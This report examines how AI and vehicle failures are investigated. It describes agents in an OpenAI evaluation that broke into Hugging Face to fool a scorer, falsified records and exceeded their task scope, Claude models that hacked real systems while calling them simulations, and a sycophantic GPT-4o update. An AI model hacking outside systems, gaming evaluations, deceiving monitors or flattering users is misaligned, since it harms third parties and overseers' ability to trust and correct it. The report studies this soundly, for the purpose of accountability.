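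Misleading summaries were harder to deal with. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that this made their overall picture too charitable.

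GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company could have analysed the confidential transcripts as a second check, if OpenAI had agreed to share them.

The investigators could not have covered this much material in six days without AI analysts. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They are also less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

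### The model they could not run

The other 95 per cent or so of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The investigators could not prompt this model. OpenAI told them that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. According to OpenAI's report, the company stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before the investigators arrived, and moved its checkpoints to restricted storage.

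The investigators therefore relied on reviewing logs. They could not attempt an exact replay, resample a decision or do a counterfactual rerun. They could have tried some of this with GPT-5.6 Sol, since the final set included 122 transcripts from agents running on it, but they do not report doing so. The results might not have applied to the other model.

One agent, in its reasoning for carrying on with the attack, acknowledged that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but added "task impossible, peers doing it". An investigator could test both of these possible triggers with access to the model. They could restore the agent's context just before this passage, remove the messages from other agents, and resample a few hundred times. They could do the same with the evidence that the task was impossible. Without the model, the investigator has only the agent's stated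 reasons, which may be as poor a guide as those in Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiment.

Even with access to the model, an investigator could not have replayed the whole attack faithfully, because hundreds of agents were responding to one another and to live services outside OpenAI. Testing a single decision would have been much more practical.

OpenAI had data on all the agents, so it could make some comparisons that the outside investigators could not. No model has ever solved 198 (22 per cent) of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also set different limits on how much reasoning agents could do, and found that the chance of an agent joining the board could rise with the limit.

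This is better evidence than a stated reason because OpenAI, not the agents, had set the tasks and the limits. It still does not show that impossible tasks caused the cheating. An agent stops once it solves its task, so an agent with an impossible task has more time to come across the board. A counterfactual rerun could test the two explanations by giving some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, then comparing how many had turned to the board after the same amount of work.

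### What the logs established

Wijk and colleagues could establish the order of events from the logs. The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task. Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and made their first successful intrusion early the next morning. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part.

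The investigators relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in, but they could check for themselves one important point, when the attackers lost access. Hugging Face reports that it cut them off on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding at about that time that their credentials no longer worked.

The logs also leave little doubt that the agents were working together. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single organiser. Other agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to run risky experiments for the group. The investigators could often see both the request and what the agent did after reading it, which is stronger evidence than similar behaviour alone.

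Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but few of them stopped. One decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another, which was probably involved in the hacking itself, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. A search found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

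The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30 per cent.

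The investigators did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. A rerun might help separate them by telling agents exactly how the scorer works before they start. If those agents attacked just as often, a wish to understand the scorer would be a poor explanation for the attacks.

### What they could not answer, or were not asked

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down, but they do not know which one, and they did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm it. As a result, they cannot say whether the agents would have managed to cheat the evaluation. Rerunning the model would not show why the agents stopped. The explanation is more likely to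 be in the records of the system that ran them.

The agreement with OpenAI left out three questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in different circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answering the second question would almost certainly require reruns, since the logs cover only the circumstances that arose.

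OpenAI used AI to review the saved reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one of these runs, agents also increasingly probed systems outside their task. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a reward for the result, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI adds that the research model was in training while agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access.

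This is a plausible account of how the model acquired its disposition, but it is also based on logs. The cheating could have increased for other reasons, such as the model becoming more capable and so finding more opportunities to cheat. OpenAI could test its account by comparing checkpoints or by repeating part of the training without those rewards, but it does not report doing either. It may still be able to run some of these tests, since it has kept checkpoints of the model in restricted storage.

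### What OpenAI could rerun

Investigators could test the software flaws without the missing model. OpenAI worked with JFrog, which develops the package server's software, to reproduce the flaws and check that the patches worked. Such tests can confirm that the agents' method worked and that the patches stop it, but they do not show why the agents used that method.

OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the incident. Its report supports this and related claims in several ways, only one of which involved letting a model act again.

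| OpenAI's claim | Evidence it gives | Did a model act again? |
|---|---|---|
| Its filters would have flagged high-risk output from the evaluation | Evaluations of the filters | No |
| Its commercial harness and hidden instructions can cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to under 1% of the usual rate | A new test based on ExploitGym | Yes |
| An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions | The reviewer's verdicts on some of the logged runs | No |
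| Its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | No test described | Not stated |

The new test is the closest thing in either report to a counterfactual rerun, but it did not start from the logged contexts. OpenAI changed the harness and the hidden instructions together, so it is unclear from the result which of them mattered. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the number of runs or name the model. If it used a different model from the one that drove the attack, the reduction might not be the same. The report also attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

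The automatic reviewer read actions that agents had already taken. In a live run, it could have blocked an action or asked the user to confirm it. An agent trained to be persistent might well have responded by looking for another route, which the reviewer might not have caught. OpenAI also gives no figure for how often the reviewer flags harmless actions, and people may start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

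Detection would have helped only if staff had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

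## Have replays explained other failures?

OpenAI's new test based on ExploitGym measured how well a safeguard worked, but it did not show why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Reruns were similarly limited for three road crashes and a bad update to ChatGPT. The explanations for the crashes came mostly from logs, and companies that reran something did so mainly to find out whether a different system would have avoided the harm.

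Road crashes leave both physical evidence and software logs, so investigators can check one against the other. Driving software also contains many rules that engineers wrote themselves. An investigator who knows those rules can often work out why a car did something without rerunning the software, which is rarely possible with a language model.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). The system was driving at about 45 mph. An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

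The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how investigators reconstructed the crash. Uber gave them data and video covering the car's 39 minutes on public roads and, at their request, played back the sensor readings and the car's movements before the impact. The investigators could then list how the software had labelled the pedestrian at each moment and where it had predicted she would go.

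| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
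| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The changing labels mattered because whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting where it would go. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed the software to treat pedestrians away from a crosswalk as likely to cross the road.

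When the software identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared violent braking after false alarms, and it relied on the operator to step in. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had programmed the system to sound an alert and slow down gently in that situation. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

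A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures is enough to show, without a rerun, that the software identified the emergency too late to stop the car within its braking limits. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second. At 44 mph, or about 19.7 metres per second, the car would need 1.4 seconds and 25 metres to reach full braking, and another 16 metres to stop. It was 41 metres from the woman a little over two seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres remained when the software identified the emergency.

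The logs are less helpful for explaining why the labels kept changing. In one passage, the NTSB says the software failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere it says the software could classify people as pedestrians away from crosswalks, but did not assign them the goal of crossing. That explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong label. To explain the label, Uber could have run the perception software with, for example, the bicycle removed from the scene or a crosswalk added to the map.

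Physical investigation also corrected a misleading record. In the video from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. From the recording alone, they might have concluded that even an attentive operator would have seen her too late. They also compared Uber's data on the car's movement with records from Volvo's control units, and both showed the same motion.

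### Rerunning the Tempe crash

Uber then simulated the scene with a version of its software from September 2018, keeping the woman's recorded positions. According to Uber, the new software correctly classified her when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and braked in time to avoid her.

This counterfactual rerun kept the scene the same and changed the software. But Uber made several changes to the software after the crash, including keeping an object's history when its label changed, accounting for people who cross outside crosswalks, and removing the delay before emergency braking. A single simulation of the new version can't separate their effects. The NTSB's description of the simulation also gives results only for the new software. Running the old version in the same simulator would have shown whether the simulator could reproduce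 the crash.

Once the simulated car brakes, the rest of the recording is a less reliable guide to what would have happened. The real woman might have stopped or hurried if the car had slowed four seconds earlier. Replays of AI agents have the same problem after the first changed action, though a pedestrian's path over a few seconds is probably easier to predict than an agent's actions.

Volvo tested a different change, which was to leave its own automatic braking system on. The XC90 came with this system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

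Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, staged the crash on a closed track with the same model of car and a motorised dummy with a bicycle, which provided a check on the first assumption. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. These tests supported the NTSB's finding that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber and Volvo engineers got both systems to work together.

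The board found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, video from inside the car showed that she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time it was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

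The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one the previous autumn. It had cameras filming its operators, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Rerunning the driving software would not have revealed any of this.

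### The Cruise taxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what the company had told regulators. A filing by Cruise (2024) contains both reports, with large parts of Exponent's blacked out.

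Exponent's engineers inspected the taxi, interviewed Cruise's staff and spent several days going through the recorded data frame by frame. They used Webviz, a program that displays the sensor data together with the objects the software was tracking and the path it was planning. Exponent supplemented this log review with calculations of speed and stopping distance.

The engineers found that the software had got the location of the impact wrong. Just before the collision, the woman was lying in the road, and the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore had an inaccurate position for her and registered a side collision. Cruise had programmed the taxi to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision like the one it registered.

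The taxi was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software judged its position unsuitable for stopping. The taxi moved off, reached 7.7 mph, and stopped only after one wheel had turned so differently from the others that the software registered a fault.

Exponent could also rule out misclassification as the reason the taxi moved, because it knew Cruise's rules. The software had repeatedly lost track of what the woman was. But Cruise had programmed the same response for a collision with a pedestrian as for one with any other object that wasn't a vehicle, so the taxi would have moved even if the software had classified her correctly.

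The engineers also considered whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman. It would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. It started 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent acknowledges that starting to brake between those two moments might have made the collision less severe, but it did not calculate by how much.

Exponent calls the mistaken side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. But according to Exponent, correcting either error might have kept the taxi still, much as the shop could prevent most false approvals by changing either its instructions or its order records. Cruise could test this by correcting the map, leaving the mistaken impact location in place, and rerunning the collision software. The unredacted text doesn't describe such a test.

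Reruns could also have informed a decision that Cruise faced the next day. Its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had improved detection of people very close to or underneath a car. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". It is hard to tell from one accident how rare a fault is, but Cruise could have simulated collisions with a person in many different positions, as Volvo did with 20 ways of crossing a road, and counted how often the software got the impact location wrong.

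Outsiders have few ways to check Exponent's conclusions. The firm relied on information from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2024), an internet and law centre at Stanford University, points out the heavy redactions and says that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Cruise describes Exponent's findings as consistent with its own analysis, which is some reassurance that Exponent interpreted the data correctly. But both analyses used Cruise's records, so they share any gaps in the data. Cruise had already updated the software and recalled its cars in November, about a month before Exponent finished.

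### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's staff discovered the dragging much sooner. An engineer worked out from data sent to the company's remote assistance centre that the taxi had moved again, and he told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise met regulators that day.

Cruise nevertheless kept telling journalists that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. In the meetings with officials, its staff played or tried to play a video of the whole accident, but they did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

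Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations. The firm had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Although Cruise's records timed the taxi's movements to within a fraction of a second, the firm could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles on a video call the next morning.

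### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise knew that it had the evidence. In Benavides v. Tesla, the parties disagreed about whether the crucial data still existed.

Local 10's *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (2025) describes a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla Model S killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, at the side of a road. The driver was allegedly using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In August 2025, a federal trial over the crash ended in a $243 million verdict against Tesla.

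Tesla said during the lawsuit that it could not find important data about the crash. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that the plaintiffs' side recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024. Tesla suggested switching them on to see what data remained, but the plaintiffs' expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, strongly advised against it. Switching on a computer can overwrite stored data, so forensic examiners usually make a copy first and work on that.

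According to the Washington Post, quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), greentheonly examined such a copy on his laptop while the plaintiffs' lawyers watched. Within minutes, he found key crash data marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision moments after it happened.

Red Hot Cyber's *Tesla under fire*, a secondary account that may be less reliable, adds that he used the data to make a detailed video reconstruction showing the pedestrians' positions and the car's movements. Such a video displays what the car recorded and can be made without running Autopilot again. A rerun would also need the right version of the software, with the recovered data as input. Finding the data was therefore essential to any investigation, with or without a rerun.

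The discovery showed that the data had survived and that Tesla had once received it, but it did not by itself explain why Tesla could not produce it. That question mattered a great deal to the plaintiffs. According to The Spokesman-Review, Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister said they had turned down a lot of money from Tesla. They wanted the public to know how, in their view, the company had deceived them, including in the long fight over the data.

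The verdict also doesn't necessarily explain the crash. A jury can decide whether a company is liable without identifying which part of a system failed or why. Someone redesigning Autopilot would need a more specific explanation.

The plaintiffs could look for their evidence without Tesla's help because it was in the crashed car and not only on a company's servers. The kettle customer would not have that advantage.

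### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI, by contrast, could run the old and new versions of GPT-4o as often as it liked, but it explained the fault much less precisely than Exponent explained the taxi's second movement.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

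OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the tests the company usually runs before an update. Standard sets of prompts measure abilities such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mainly test for direct harm by malicious users. Experts also try the model, and an A/B test compares how a small number of ordinary users respond to the new and old versions.

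The results for this update were generally good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test may have been biased in the model's favour, just as the earlier overloads biased de Havilland's cabin test towards a long life. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge A/B tests. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, the training would encourage flattery, which would then show up as an improvement in the test.

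OpenAI's explanation changed over a few days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback. A later account, published on 2 May, covers more of the training process. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

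The company called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". In some cases, it had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory generally had this effect.

The rollback is the best evidence in these accounts. Users got more balanced answers when OpenAI restored the old model, which strongly suggests that something in the update caused the problem. But the rollback reversed all the changes at once, so, like Uber's simulation, it could not show which of them mattered. The emergency edit to the hidden instructions is even weaker evidence about the cause, because an instruction can suppress a tendency whatever its source.

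OpenAI was well placed to test the explanation further. It says that it often tests adjustments to training separately before combining them, so it may already have had versions of the model with only one change each. It could have sent the same conversations to all of them, including some in which the faulty model had flattered users, and compared how often each version flattered them. If each version did this only slightly more often than the original model, but the combined model did it much more often, the explanation would be considerably stronger.

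OpenAI would have needed to train more models to find out which changes had to combine to cause the failure, since even three changes have eight possible combinations. Anthropic's engineers had an easier task with their compiler bug because they could run the faulty operation by itself. A reward signal, by contrast, affects the weights throughout training, so no single operation contains the fault.

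OpenAI's account includes none of these comparisons and no figures for how often either version flattered users. The company said it was still trying to fully understand what had gone wrong, so it may have learned more later. The explanation it published is plausible but untested. It did lead to a sensible change, as OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases.

### How to measure what replay adds

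Investigators of the crashes explained a good deal without rerunning the faulty software. This does not show that replay is of little use, because it is impossible to tell from their reports what a rerun would have found. The cases also differ in the type of system, the investigators' access and the amount of public information.

An experiment could separate the value of replay from that of better logs. Researchers would collect AI failures with known causes and randomly assign investigators to one of four groups. Two groups would get ordinary logs and two would get complete ones, and only one group in each pair could rerun the model. All investigators would have the same time and budget, so those using replay would have less of both for reading the logs.

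Researchers should measure how often each group identifies the right cause. They should also ask investigators to predict how the failure rate would change after edits nobody has tried, and to propose a fix, which the researchers would test on fresh runs. Investigators should state how confident they are, because a dramatic change in one rerun could make someone more certain of a wrong explanation. Researchers would miss this if they recorded only the number of correct answers.

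The experiment would have to be fairly large. If half the investigations succeed without replay and 70 per cent succeed with it, researchers would need about 93 investigations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They would need considerably more to test whether replay helps only when the logs are complete. An experiment of that size might be practical with AI systems as the investigators, but it would be expensive with human teams that each take weeks.

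Choosing the failures would also be difficult, because causes that researchers plant may be unrealistically easy to find, and the causes of natural failures aren't reliably known. Researchers could score explanations of natural failures by how well they predict the results of new reruns, but this would give no credit for finding causes outside the model. An investigator who correctly blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators would score nothing, so a panel would have to judge such findings separately.

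### The cases compared

The explanations of the Uber and Cruise failures came mostly from logs and knowledge of the software's rules. In the Tesla case, the crucial step was recovering the log. GPT-4o was the only one of these cases in which the main evidence about the cause came from running a different version, and that evidence implicated the update as a whole without identifying which part was responsible.

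| Case | What was logged | What was rerun | What that established | What stayed unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Sensor data, labels and predicted paths; video of the road and the operator | The scene, with newer Uber software; Volvo's braking system, in simulation and on a track | From the logs, how the software mispredicted the woman's path; from the reruns, that other systems could probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity | Why the labels kept changing; which of Uber's software changes were necessary |
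| Cruise, 2023 | Sensor data, tracked objects, planned path and wheel speeds | Nothing, according to the unredacted text | From the logs, that a mistaken side impact and a map error led the taxi to move again | Whether a correct map alone would have kept it still; how often the software would make the same mistake |
| Benavides v. Tesla, 2025 | Data in the car's Autopilot unit; a snapshot sent to Tesla | Reportedly, a video reconstruction from the recovered data | From the recovered data, that the record had survived and Tesla had received it | Why Tesla could not produce the data |
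| GPT-4o, 2025 | Test results, user ratings and usage patterns | The previous model, restored for all users | That something in the update was very probably responsible | Which training changes mattered, and how much |

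## Who has the power to investigate, and on what terms?

Cruise hired the engineers who explained its taxi's crash, and OpenAI itself explained the update that made its model flatter users. Uber supplied the data on the Tempe crash, but the NTSB could have compelled it to. People trust the NTSB's findings partly because it has such powers. The outsiders who investigated AI agents in 2026 had none and depended on agreements with the companies concerned.

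### What the law gives the NTSB

Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974. The FAA, which is part of that department, approves aircraft designs and writes safety rules, so a crash may expose one of its mistakes. The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must formally respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

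Under title 49 of the US Code, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena witnesses and documents, take testimony under oath and ask a court to enforce its demands. Its investigation generally takes priority over those of other federal agencies. It alone decides how to test the evidence, including who carries out each test and who may watch. Boeing therefore had no right to take the 737's rudder valve, test it in private and announce the result.

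The NTSB still needs manufacturers' help, since few outsiders understand a valve as well as the engineers who designed it. But its rules let people and organisations join an investigation as parties only if their staff, products or activities had some part in the accident and they can offer technical expertise. The rules exclude lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages. Parties work under the board's direction and may not publicise what they learn without its permission. In 2018, the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in California for releasing information about it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The board could still demand evidence from the company.

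Critics of the party system object that the firms with the most to lose can influence the inquiry. These firms help collect the facts, often expect to be sued over the accident, and may know more about the technology than the board's staff. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied the system for the board in the late 1990s, warned about these conflicts of interest and recommended using outside experts more. The victims' families, who may also be suing, have no equivalent role.

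Defenders reply that the parties' interests often conflict, so they check one another. In the flight 427 investigation, the pilots' union and Boeing each had strong reasons to challenge the other's account. The board also keeps the parties out of its analysis, and in that case it found against Boeing. But a party can do harm before the analysis begins by failing to mention a test or document that nobody else knows about. The board can subpoena documents, which gives some protection, but investigators have to know what to ask for.

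The board publishes a docket for each major investigation, containing factual reports, interview transcripts and test results, so outsiders can challenge its conclusions using much of the same evidence. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a civil action for damages. Courts can still admit investigators' factual reports, so the rule mainly keeps the board's opinion about the cause out of these lawsuits. AI companies don't have this protection when they invite an outside investigator, which gives them a reason to limit what the investigator may publish.

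### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 July the three organisations agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was sensible, given how many of the tasks were impossible. But it let the investigators consider how far the benchmark was to blame, while the agreement excluded the role of training.

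OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first message boards and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator rights over the package server that day, but the investigators' terms did not allow them to check this. The agreement also barred the investigators from judging OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, all of which the NTSB would normally expect to examine.

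The company could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. Readers can't check this, though Wijk and colleagues had little reason to conceal a dispute over something important.

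Wijk and colleagues took no payment beyond the API credits. But they acknowledge that they knew they might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less need to worry about losing future access, because an airline cannot refuse to take part in the next investigation.

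METR and Redwood nevertheless think the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in during its own investigation, made busy staff available and invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data. Without outside investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

Some online commenters on the report objected to the small team, the narrow questions and OpenAI's control over the text. One wanted a neutral investigator with the NTSB's level of access and editorial independence, required by law if companies would not accept one. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who note that the only outsiders known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent".

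The critics are right about the terms, but they have not shown that OpenAI used them to mislead anyone. The terms were weak because OpenAI could have declined to fill the gaps in the data, and the investigators would then have published without learning that some agents had falsified their records. The August report does not seem to have ended the relationship, since in October METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring systems by one of its staff and one of Redwood's.

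### Anthropic's reruns and METR's inquiry

METR's next incident investigation began on better terms. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their reasoning.

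In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its original search of about 141,000 had missed. One set revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore improved the evidence before METR reported anything.

Anthropic also reran the models, and the results changed its explanation. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation. Anthropic edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible, then resampled the model from points in the transcript. The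 model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

This result makes it hard to explain the model's conduct by its stated belief. In another test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs one at a time, without the preceding context. Those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

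The reruns also cast doubt on what had looked like good behaviour. In one of the other incidents, an internal research model abandoned its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic resampled that run, the model usually carried on attacking, so it may have stopped by chance. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

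These are the most informative reruns of a real agent incident so far, and they corrected a mistaken reading of the logs. But Anthropic chose the edits, ran them on its own models and interpreted the results. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check whether the reasoning contains what the company describes. Checking the resampling results also requires access to the model, and outsiders cannot use the internal research model. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, and outsiders have less evidence to work with because they lack the training data.

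METR's agreement with Anthropic could provide an independent check. It lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, compared with six days at OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with the investigators, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* also reports. In July, METR had wanted outside experts to be able to go beyond documents by running the models involved and analysing their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

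METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The eight weeks, counted from the announcement on 9 September, ended in early November. Later that month, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no report on the four incidents. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits the OpenAI investigation. METR did publish a study of Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that it concerned the pace of AI development and was separate from the incident inquiry.

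### Permission to publish

Anthropic has changed its terms for outside reviewers more generally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement that let the company veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they based the review solely on the company's internal report.

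Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish on risks and incidents without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact limited categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, likewise emphasises that the company has no veto.

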